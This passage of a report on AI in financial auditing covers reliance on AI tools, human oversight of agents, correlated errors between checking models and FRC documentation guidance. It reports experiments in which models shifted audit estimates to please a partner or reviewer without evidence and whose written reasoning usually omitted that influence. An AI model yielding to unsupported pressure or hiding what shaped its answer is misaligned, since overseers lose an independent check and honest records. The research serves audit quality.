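| More structured | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked orderly, auditors whose firm's evidence came from AI would have left $16.8 million of the difference uncorrected, about twice as much as those whose evidence came from a human. Managers could still bias the orderly method by choosing which price indices to use. When the bank relied on its staff's judgement, it made no statistically significant difference whether the firm's evidence came from AI or a human.

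This result is less solid than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who could not correctly say who had supplied the firm's evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. With all 199 participants included, the extra effect of combining the AI system with an orderly method was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, so a senior who now uses it every week might well react differently.

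Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) think some auditors discount good advice when it comes from a machine because they are protecting their self-esteem. Their article, *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, summarises two experiments that they published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. According to Moone (2026), in *Study*, the participants were highly experienced auditors from major firms in the Netherlands, who worked in person with pen and paper.

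The auditors evaluated a discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a present value. The client's managers had proposed an aggressive rate, and a specialist advised the auditors that it was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the case, but in some versions the specialist had relied more on AI. Before the case, the auditors wrote about either their weakest or their strongest professional skills. Many ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest.

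Auditors who had written about their weaknesses gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI and considered the specialist less competent, so they were more likely to accept the managers' rate. Those who had written about their strengths did not discount the advice. A second experiment added a neutral group who wrote about their commute, and the strengths group gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group did. Moone reports strong effects but gives no figures for their size.

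The specialist was right in every version of this case, so trusting the advice more was always an improvement. These experiments therefore can't show whether the writing exercise also makes auditors accept bad AI advice, which a firm adopting it would want to know.

### What the experiments leave open

None of the auditors in these four studies worked with a language model. Li and colleagues studied older data analytics, and the 84 auditors had an analytics tool. Amadeus was a fictional valuation system, and the Dutch auditors read about a human specialist who had used AI. The errors and biases were also in the client's figures rather than in anything a tool had written.

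CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novice auditors who used generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors who did not. Experienced auditors who used it did best. The experiment provides good evidence that the technology can help with that task, but it provides little evidence about human review, because the researchers compared what people could find with and without AI's help.

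A more relevant test may come from Holmstrom and Peters, who proposed two experiments with 120 auditors each in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* In the first, junior auditors would either analyse a bank's loan losses themselves or have a ChatGPT-based tool do most of the work and then document the outcome. The researchers predict that using the tool will reduce auditors' motivation.

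In the second experiment, more senior auditors would do the same task and then judge another client's loan losses without the tool. The second case would include some obvious problems and others that an auditor could find only by connecting several facts. Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who had used the tool would judge this case less well, and that a short exercise about what makes work rewarding would reduce the harm. They do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

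Even their results would not show how often auditors catch AI errors, because they chose a first task that the tool can complete without human help. Firms that rely on auditors to review a language model's work therefore depend on a catch rate that nobody seems to have measured.

### Too much trust and too little

Findings of over-reliance and under-reliance are compatible, because the same auditor can do both. Suppose an auditor who has become wary of AI reviews 100 outputs, ten of which are wrong, and rejects 30 of them, choosing no better than at random. On average, this auditor rejects 27 correct outputs and accepts seven wrong ones. Telling auditors to be more sceptical of AI could produce this result. Audit quality depends on whether auditors can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a general attitude to AI does little to help them do that.

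In the experiments, both kinds of mistake tended to favour the client. Auditors ignored an inherited analytic when it pointed to possible fraud, discounted an AI system when it contradicted the bank, and leaned on an impressive tool when the partner already wanted less scepticism. Each mistake also saved them an argument or extra work. Auditors may plausibly trust a tool too much when it finds nothing wrong and too little when it finds a problem. This is a guess, since none of the studies tested it directly, but if it is right, firms should worry most about how closely auditors check clean results.

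The effort of checking also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A citation that takes the auditor straight to a lease clause meets this condition, but a ten-paragraph explanation of a bad-debt estimate probably doesn't.

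How a firm describes its tools also matters here, and not only how sophisticated it says they are. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that Commerford and Ulla found that auditors' reliance on an AI's estimates depended partly on what the firm said about the AI's ability to adapt. The researchers advise firms to be open about adaptability, uncertainty and oversight.

### Who will review the work if AI does the junior jobs?

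Auditors have traditionally learned to recognize a suspicious invoice by handling many ordinary ones, but much of that work is now going to AI. The seniors in the Commerford experiment had about four years' experience. If a firm gave all its invoice matching to AI in 2026, its seniors with that much experience in 2030 would never have matched invoices themselves, though some would be reviewing the AI's matches.

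Seethamraju and Hecimovic's *AI Use in Auditing* distinguishes this from the loss of existing skills. Some evidence for the latter comes from medicine. Rogelberg (2025) reports that endoscopists who had been using AI during colonoscopies detected abnormalities less often once they no longer had it. Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on auditors.

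Seethamraju and Hecimovic of the University of Sydney interviewed seven audit partners, four other auditors and managers, two technology specialists and a senior manager at a professional body. Most of the 14 had ties to Big 4 firms. The interviewees had not yet seen a clear loss of competence and generally thought firms could manage the risk. Their firms limited AI tools to narrow tasks, tried to make the process visible to users, and trained junior staff in technology. The tools were mostly optional, but managers who did not use one had to explain why.

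Some of these measures do little for the skills a reviewer needs. Technology training teaches juniors how to operate a tool, but they could finish it without ever reading a difficult contract. An optional tool protects manual skills only if teams sometimes decline to use it, and having to explain that choice discourages them. The firms also relied on auditors being able to review AI's work because they had once done it by hand. That is reasonable today, but the firms will have fewer such auditors every year.

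One partner described a dilemma in which both the auditor and the AI need experience of manual work. A tool limited to small tasks would get too little data to become good at them, while a tool that took over difficult judgements would deprive auditors of practice. The same partner expected some routine skills to become obsolete. That is surely right for some, since few people regret that auditors no longer add up columns by hand. But it is hard to know which routine tasks also teach judgement, and a firm may not find out until the people who learned from them have left.

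These interviews are better evidence of what firms intend than of whether their controls work. The interviewees had good reason to describe the controls favourably, and Seethamraju and Hecimovic acknowledge that the findings may appear optimistic. They published the findings in 2025, before the recent launches of agentic tools.

In a survey reported in Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, auditors generally trusted first-year staff to use AI only for administrative support, gathering and summarising information, and looking for patterns in data. Those limits are sensible if the concern is that beginners will misuse AI, but beginners also learn by summarising documents and looking through data themselves. The FRC lists the erosion of human expertise among the risks of AI but leaves it out of its guidance, which deals only with risks to quality on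 individual audits.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. On an audit, a junior could match 20 of 200 invoices by hand before seeing the tool's results. This would take an hour at three minutes per invoice, and comparing the junior's matches with the tool's would also provide a small check on the tool.

### Can people keep up with agents?

Many AI vendors agree with participants in the IAASB's roundtables that human oversight has to stay. The head of a company that builds AI for accountants argues in an Accounting Today opinion piece that removing humans from the loop would be the quickest way to destroy the profession.

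An agentic tool chooses its own steps, so a firm cannot test every sequence in advance, and somebody has to notice when the tool does something unsuitable. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but argue that people may be unable to do the job. An agent produces plans, messages, drafts and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. Its repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Long use of automation also weakens the skills that oversight requires.

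One position paper draws partly on Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a system automates, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The paper's evidence about AI agents is newer and comes largely from programmers, including their own accounts of losing concentration. The paper contains no data on auditors.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They think better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can increase unjustified trust and do nothing for a reviewer who is already tired.

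The argument from speed seems weaker for audits than for programming. An audit agent spends much of its time reading documents, and the firm usually has days or weeks before the partner signs the opinion. Reviewers can therefore take longer to check the agent's tests than the agent took to run them.

Volume is a more serious problem. If an agent makes 3,000 document matches and each takes two minutes to check, a full review would take 100 hours. A reviewer with five hours can check 150 matches, or 5% of them. If the reviewer picks those matches at random and catches 80% of the errors in them, they will catch about 4% of all the errors.

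The reviewer could catch many more errors by knowing where to look. If 60% of the errors were in the 150 matches they checked, they would catch 48% of the total. Control points should therefore be placed where certification found weaknesses, and a firm that doesn't know its tool's weaknesses will get little from its control points. A random check would still expose a run that had gone badly wrong, as with the unselected contracts.

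So a firm may need a person to catch an agent's errors, and assign someone to do it, but still miss them. How often this happens on audits is unknown, but the signs from other businesses are discouraging. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all its content before use. In a more recent survey, reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% said that AI errors had reached their board or people outside the organisation.

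### Deciding before seeing the output

The most-studied remedies are cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they see the AI's answer or before they accept it. *AI Watchdog* concludes from earlier experiments that these measures reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did worst with participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking.

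*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. In a busy audit season, a team might type a careless first answer just to see the tool's answer.

Audit firms could limit the burden by reserving the method for important judgements. When the output is a list, the method also helps estimate how many items both the auditor and the tool missed. Suppose an auditor writes down ten risks before opening the tool's list of 20, which includes eight of those ten. The tool may then have found about 80% of all the risks, which would put the total at about 25. The two lists contain 22 different risks between them, so roughly three would be missing from both.

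This calculation assumes that the two lists are independent. In practice, the auditor and the tool will both notice the obvious risks, so the calculation probably underestimates how many risks both missed. An auditor who reads the tool's list first can't make the calculation.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Firms could also test their reviewers directly by planting known errors in a tool's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Testing reviewers this way differs from planting errors in a client's data, which tests the tool.

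If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the firm would estimate their catch rate at 60%. If they also found 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, and they missed 20. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%, so the reviewers could have missed anywhere from about seven to 53 real errors. A firm would have to combine results from many reviewers to get a useful figure, and the planted errors would have to be about as hard to notice as real ones.

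An audit firm could test whether its reviewers treat AI differently from colleagues by giving them all the same faulty working paper, telling half that a junior wrote it and half that an AI tool did. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a similar design in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score that they attributed to either a person or an AI.

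There is very little evidence on how well reviewers of AI agents would do in such tests. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of the people at leading AI developers who review what AI monitors flag.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring how long reviews take. If reviewers spend less and less time but approve just as often, they may have stopped paying attention, or they may have become quicker with practice. Planted errors could help show which explanation is right. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are forms of workplace surveillance. Staff who know the firm is measuring them may learn to hunt for planted errors or leave files open to look busy.

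A firm that planted errors in a live audit to test its reviewers would have to remove every one before anyone relied on the work. Testing reviewers on copies of finished audits would be safer, though they might be more careful than usual if they knew it was a test.

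## AI checking AI: when a second check adds protection

A person with five hours can check about 150 of an agent's 3,000 document matches, while a second AI model could check them all overnight. The FRC's guidance suggests several kinds of machine check. How much protection a second check adds depends on whether it catches the first tool's errors, and models often make the same errors.

### Four kinds of machine check

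Suppose a tool gives a lease's end date as 2031, but an amendment letter extended the lease to 2036.

Fixed rules, such as those that reject implausible dates, are the cheapest check. They work the same way every time, but they will accept a wrong date, such as 2031, if it is plausible.

The tool can also attempt the task several times, and a person or a model then picks the best answer or combines the answers. This reduces random errors. If each attempt is wrong 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the model misreads the amendment letter every time, all three attempts will give the same wrong answer, 2031.

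The same model can review its own work under different instructions. The FRC thinks this can be meaningful if the new prompt sets different priorities. A model that left a rent guarantee out of a short summary may find it when prompted to look only for guarantees. A second prompt is less likely to help if the model can't interpret the clause correctly.

A different model may understand something the first one didn't, because models differ in their abilities and biases. Using a different model is the best of the four checks for catching faulty reasoning and distortion, provided the second model doesn't make the same mistake.

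*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from audit work. It gave ten models 45 completed workpapers from synthetic audits and asked them to correct any errors. A workpaper passed only if it met every item on a marking list, which averaged about ten items. Claude Opus 5.5 improved the workpapers most, raising the number that passed from 13 to 28. The other 17 still failed, and the models' corrections made some workpapers worse. A firm could reduce that risk by having the reviewing model propose changes for a person to accept.

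In the same benchmark, Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time when it prepared the workpapers itself, but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 of 45 tasks. It must therefore have had both passes and failures on at least 13 tasks, so comparing its attempts would have revealed some of the problems. Other errors were matters of judgement. Some agents, for example, checked customers' payments against a report the client had prepared instead of the bank statement. If an agent makes this choice every time, comparing its attempts will not reveal the error.

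### The arithmetic of independence

Two checks are independent if the chance that one misses an error is the same whether or not the other missed it. If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, 10% of 10%, or 1%, will get past both.

In practice, checkers tend to struggle with the same bad scans and ambiguous clauses. The correlation between their misses, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each has a miss rate of *p*, then:

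Share of errors that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share under independence, and the second is the extra share from the overlap. With *p* = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the result is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The second checker catches only 45% of the errors that the first missed, compared with 90% if the two checkers were independent.

If the checkers have different miss rates, *p* and *q*, the formula becomes *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

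With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often all of them miss the same error. For example, if three checkers each miss half of all errors and no two are correlated, the share that all three miss could be anything from zero to 25%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. A firm that adds a fourth and fifth model may therefore get less protection than it would expect from those correlations.

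### Does a second vendor help?

Recent measurements suggest that buying the second model from another vendor often does little to make its errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and recorded when they chose wrongly. Chen measured errors on a mixture of exam questions. The last column below applies the formula to the correlations from both studies, assuming that each checker misses 10% of errors.

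| Study and pair of models | Correlation of errors | Errors that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: leading models, different vendors | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues: two Gemini models | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: leading model and small open model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Chen: same vendor | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Chen: different vendors | 0.46 | 5.1% |

Changing vendors made little difference in either study. The correlation was even higher, at 0.56, among the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that Hossain and colleagues tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

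The small open model looks much better in the table only because the last column gives every checker the same miss rate. In the experiment, the leading models were wrong about 11% of the time and the small ones about 34%. At those rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.3% for two leading models. The small model would also raise far more false alarms.

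These results don't carry over to every task or pair of models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors overlapped more with a Gemma model's than with a smaller Qwen model's. None of these experiments involved leases or invoices, so a firm would have to measure the overlap on its own work.

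An audit firm should measure the second model's catch rate on errors that the first tool has actually made. As *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out, a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones that a particular model tends to make. If certification turned up 100 errors by the lease tool and the second model caught 60 of them, the catch rate to use would be 60%, even if the second model caught 95% of planted errors.

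### Combining the results

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Together, one review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

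Low correlation between two checkers' misses is of limited use when both checkers are weak. Song's counts imply a correlation of only about 0.31 for the mixed pair, but 43% of the errors still got past both reviewers because each missed more than half on its own.

How a firm combines the checkers' answers also matters. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models searched for 24 known faults in tests of AI agents. Together they found 20, compared with 13 for the best single model, but counting only the faults that a majority found would have reduced the total to 11. A firm can catch more errors by investigating anything that any checker flags, although it will also get more false alarms.

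Voting also did badly in an accounting test. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether passages from company accounts met particular requirements of the international accounting standards. The models disagreed on about 44% of the 19,998 pairs of passage and requirement, and people decided those cases. The majority vote matched the human answer in 64.1% of them, less often than Gemini alone (73.7%), mainly because GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" to almost all of them. Always answering "not applicable" would have matched 73.9%. A classifier trained on the human answers, which used both the text and the votes, matched 82.4%.

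Nobody checked the other 11,161 pairs, on which all three models agreed, so the error rate for those pairs is unknown. An audit firm that sent only disagreements to its staff would also not know how often the agreed answers were wrong. It could estimate that rate by having staff check a small random sample of them.

### When the tool changes its answer to match the reviewer

A human reviewer and an AI tool can also stop being independent if the tool changes its answer when the reviewer disagrees. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this with twelve combinations of model and reasoning configuration. The model played a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer and estimated an allowance for bad debts, a reserve for obsolete stock or a warranty reserve, with two cases for each.

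In one case, management had recorded an allowance of $850,000, while the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. After the model gave its own estimate, it received a message that someone had reviewed the estimate and thought it too high or too low. The message gave no reason or new evidence. It came from the engagement partner, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

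The table shows the average change for six of the twelve settings, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the midpoint of the team's expectation. The first number is the response to "too high", which pushes toward management's figure, and the second is the response to "too low".

| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
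| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

The partner's message had a statistically significant effect in nine of the twelve settings, compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's messages each had a significant effect in seven of the twelve, though only three of the colleague's seven results survived a correction for multiple tests. When the CFO called the estimate too high, Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials, while Opus, Sonnet and all the GPT-6 settings never lowered it.

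Wang also added a hint of a promotion from the partner or a job from the CFO. The models then changed their estimates less and often described the hint as a threat to their independence. But both hints also praised the model, and the praise itself may partly explain why the changes were smaller.

These results make agreement between a partner and a tool harder to interpret. In the bad-debt case, Sonnet's average response to the partner's "too high" would lower the estimate by about $220,000. If the two then agreed on a figure, part of that agreement would come from the partner's influence on the model, even though it would look as if two checks had reached the same result. The model's written explanation would seldom reveal this, because models that changed their estimates usually worked out the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases. A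 firm that tested a model only against client pressure could easily miss the problem.

The partner could avoid this by forming a view before seeing the tool's first answer, then comparing the two. Wang suggests instructing the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested this. Wang also warns that two AI reviewers might come to agree by deferring to each other, which the experiment did not test either.

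The experiment leaves out much of what auditors do. The models had no tools, so they could not open a ledger or look up a customer's payments. The cases had no known right answer, so a change of estimate was not necessarily a mistake, and the partner may have been right. Each model received only one challenge, and no human auditors did the same task for comparison.

A real CFO would also usually offer arguments and documents. When management's explanation came with three supporting documents, the models' first estimates were 9 to 70 points closer to management's figure. That shift is reasonable if the documents are genuine, but it means a model that resists a bare complaint from the CFO might not resist a well-prepared one.

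### The closed-system objection

Arno Schalck, technology chief of the accounting group PIA, warns in Nyenrode Business University's *AI in auditing* (2026) that using AI to validate AI could create a closed system in which errors are hard to detect. He is most concerned about interpretations and recommendations, where it is difficult to measure whether an answer is right.

Schalck still favours AI checks. His group runs hundreds of them on some files, sometimes more than a thousand, and he says people never used to do many of these checks or merely ticked them off. He considers the AI checks an improvement even if only 90% are correct. This is a fair argument when the alternative is no check at all. But at that rate about 100 of every 1,000 checks would be wrong, and the benefit could disappear if staff checked less themselves because the AI had found nothing.

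The usual reply to the objection is that rules and outside evidence open the system, which they do in different ways. A rule that recalculates a total doesn't share a language model's blind spots, so its misses should be less correlated with the model's. But rules have their own gaps, and Panda's fixed rules caught only about half of the altered accounts. Rules also use the same client data as the models, so forged documents that agree with the ledger could get past both.

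Only evidence from outside the client, such as the customer confirmations in the earlier forgery example, helps with that. The objection is therefore weak for tasks such as matching invoices, as long as the firm also obtains some evidence from third parties.

It applies much more strongly to estimates such as a bad-debt allowance, which neither rules nor outside evidence can settle in advance. Models also seem especially alike when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. Those models are old, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, and 0.91 between repeated estimates by the same model. At a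 correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 estimates reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. If three models all estimate that 3% of a client's debts will go unpaid, the auditor has little more evidence than one model's estimate would provide.

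## Documentation and responsibility: what the audit file shows and who answers for it

An audit file holds the auditors' plans, tests, evidence and conclusions. Under ISA (UK) 230, the British standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the audit team did, what it found, and how it reached its significant judgements and conclusions. That reader might be a regulator's inspector who opens the file two years later. Spoken explanations from the team can clarify the written record but cannot replace it.

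### What belongs on the file

The FRC's June 2025 guidance applies this test to AI tools. In announcing it, the FRC (2025) said that the guidance was not prescriptive and added no new requirements. A firm can keep much of the record centrally, once for all its audits, and put on each file only what concerns that audit:

| Subject | Firm's central record | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and, broadly, how | Brief description, and how the tool helped to assess risk or obtain evidence |
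| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | Version of the tool and model that the team used |
| Suitability | Criteria for using the tool | How this audit met the criteria, and how the team ensured that the input data was complete and accurate |
| Approval | Certification records | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit |
| Inputs and settings | Choice of model, its main components, source of test data | Data and prompts that the team entered, and any settings it changed |
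| Results | Training on how to interpret the output | How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan more work |

Firms can keep some documentation centrally instead of on each audit file. For example, if a firm's software blocks every version of a tool except the latest approved one, the FRC accepts a central record of that control in place of a version number on each file. It generally expects more central documentation for widely used tools and more on the audit file for unusual ones. A team that writes its own prompt for one client should therefore keep that prompt on the client's file.

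Splitting the record saves a lot of repetition, but the reader needs both halves. If 150 audit files refer to one certification record, and the firm overwrites that record after each update, an inspector will find test results for a version that many of the audit teams never used.

If a vendor's full development history is unavailable, the FRC accepts independent assurance in the firm's central record. When a vendor updates its tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. This record is weaker because an inspector can learn how the firm monitored the tool but not which model the team used on a particular day.

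The file may not need to mention some tools, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methodology. Teams may also be able to write less about a tool if they check all its output against the cited sources. The FRC gives the example of a language model that researches a client's business environment. Writing less is sensible for the facts the model reports, since the sources support them. But checking citations does not reveal omissions, so if the team also relied on the research being complete, a reader still needs to know how the team produced it.

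The FRC also warns against writing too much, because time spent on documentation is time not spent on the audit.

### A file entry for an AI-selected sample

In the FRC's contract example, the team records that it used an AI tool, how the audit met the criteria for using it, which contracts the tool selected, what risk signals they showed and what tests the team then performed. Here is how that might look for an invented client with 8,000 contracts and a 31 December year-end:

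| Part of the entry | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The tool selected contracts with a high risk of wrongly recorded revenue. The evidence comes from the team's tests of those contracts. |
| Tool | Version 3.2, with a model on the firm's approved list for January. The team used the standard prompts and score threshold. |
| Criteria | The contracts are in English and of the types on which the firm tested the tool. |
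| Input | The 8,000 contracts agree with the client's register. The team traced 40 sales from the ledger to the register and found none missing. The tool could not read six scans, so the team tested those contracts too. |
| Selection | 64 contracts scored above the threshold. An appendix lists their scores and risk signals. |
| Referred questions | The tool referred nine passages to the team. An appendix gives the answers and reasons. |
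| Findings | On contract 4417, the customer could reject a machine until it passed a test at the customer's factory. It passed in February, but the client recorded the £310,000 sale in December. The client corrected this. The other 69 contracts had no errors. |
| Unselected contracts | The team searched for the same clause elsewhere and found it in four contracts that scored below the threshold. It tested all four, found no errors and reported the low scores to the firm's technology team. |
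| Conclusion | With the other work on revenue, the team has enough evidence that the client recorded contract revenue in the right period. |

A hurried team might write only "AI tool selected 64 high-risk contracts, no uncorrected errors", which would be true but would not tell a reader whether the tool had received all 8,000 contracts or what the error on contract 4417 implied for the rest. The entry on unselected contracts is especially important because nobody tested the remaining 7,926. The four low scores might mean that the tool underrates this kind of clause, so a reader needs to see that the team noticed them and what it did in response.

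### Repeating a run, explaining an output and justifying a conclusion

Suppose contract 4417 scored 82. Repeating the run means giving the tool the same contracts and getting 82 again. Explaining the output means finding out why the tool gave that score, perhaps because of a refund clause in section 12. Justifying the conclusion means showing that the client recorded £310,000 too early, which requires the contract and the February test certificate.

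A team can repeat a tool's result, explain it, or support its own audit conclusion without being able to do the other two. A tool that misreads a lease's end date the same way every time gives repeatable but wrong answers. An explanation of contract 4417's risk score shows why the contract looked risky, but not whether the revenue was wrong. The team's conclusion about the contract would stand even if the tool never scored it 82 again. Human auditors can't always repeat their choices either. An experienced manager who picks a contract because something about it seems odd might pick a different one next week.

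The test in ISA (UK) 230 is mainly about justification. Being able to repeat and explain the tool's output matters more when nobody checks that output directly. The team's case for leaving 7,926 contracts untested depends partly on the tool's ability to find risky ones, so the file has to reference test results for the version the team used.

Random variation is one obstacle to repeating a run. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable option, but small rounding differences on a vendor's computers can still change the result.

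Variation between runs has the most effect on contracts that score near the selection threshold. Suppose 40 contracts always score above the threshold and another 48 are borderline, each with a 50% chance of selection in any run. Each run will select 64 contracts on average, but two runs will have only about 52 in common. The team should save the list it used, because the tool may not produce that list again.

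When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC lets the team judge whether to document every run or only the last. That seems too lenient when the runs select different items. If a borderline contract contains an error and each run independently has a 50% chance of selecting it, the chance that at least one of three runs leaves it out is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A team under pressure could keep the most convenient list, and a file with only the final run would look normal. Saving every list automatically, with the team's reason for each new run, would take very little effort and need not add much reading.

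Updates are a more permanent obstacle, since a vendor may withdraw the old model. Regulators often examine audits years later. Accounting Today's *PwC and UK partner hit with £3M fine over Babcock audit* (2026) reported a fine in July 2026 over audits of the 2019 and 2020 financial years. Few vendors are likely to keep a 2026 language model available until 2032. A version number would still identify the right certification record, but only the saved inputs and outputs would show what happened on the audit.

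### Does a model's reasoning show how it reached its answer?

The FRC suggests that a tool could help auditors interpret its outputs correctly by showing its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text affects the answer because the model takes it into account as it continues, but the text may leave out other factors that also affected the answer.

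In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

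Those models are now old, but the newer ones in Wang's experiment with audit estimates also usually failed to mention the challenge that had changed their answer. The audit file should therefore contain the whole exchange with the tool, including follow-up messages. The FRC's list already covers prompts, so this only requires reading that word broadly.

The FRC's suggestion still makes sense for its stated purpose of preventing misinterpretation. The text may also be more informative on hard tasks, where the model needs the intermediate steps to get the answer.

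The FRC accepts approximate explanations, including ones that other software constructs afterwards, and doesn't require them to reveal a model's inner workings. For the journal-entry tool described earlier, the FRC mentions SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of an entry, such as its value or posting time, contributed to the anomaly score.

A firm can test some of the tool's explanations. If the tool attributes the score of 82 to the refund clause, testers can delete the clause and run the contract again. A score that stays at 82 would suggest that something else caused it, or that several signals were each enough. Because scores vary, the testers would need to run both versions several times. This is too much work to do for every contract, but it would fit well into certification.

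### The partner and the firm

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable". In Britain, both the firm and the Responsible Individual, the engagement partner authorised to sign the audit report, are accountable. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* reports that a group of UK accountancy bodies took a similar position in a draft ethics statement in June 2026.

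Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the partner's responsibility for the individual audit comes from ISA (UK) 220 and the firm's responsibility comes from ISQM (UK) 1. The partner must make sure that the team used the tool properly on that client's audit and obtained enough evidence. The firm must identify risks to audit quality, respond to them and monitor whether the responses work. It must also give ultimate responsibility for its quality management system to its chief executive, managing partner or an equivalent.

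A partner can rely on the firm's testing of a tool, but has to respond to signs that the results don't hold for a particular client. Suppose the contract tool misses most refund clauses because the firm never tested it on them. The certification record showed that the tool had passed, so the partner had no practical way of learning about the problem from it. The firm's system is clearly at fault. But if the team's own tests found two missed refund clauses and the team did nothing, the partner also has to answer for that.

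In the United States, the PCAOB's QC 1000 will require firms that audit under PCAOB standards to run a similar quality system. The PCAOB (2025) postponed the standard by a year to 15 December 2026. In September, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments that will take effect the same day if the US Securities and Exchange Commission approves them. None of the announced changes concerns AI specifically, but several could affect how firms manage it.

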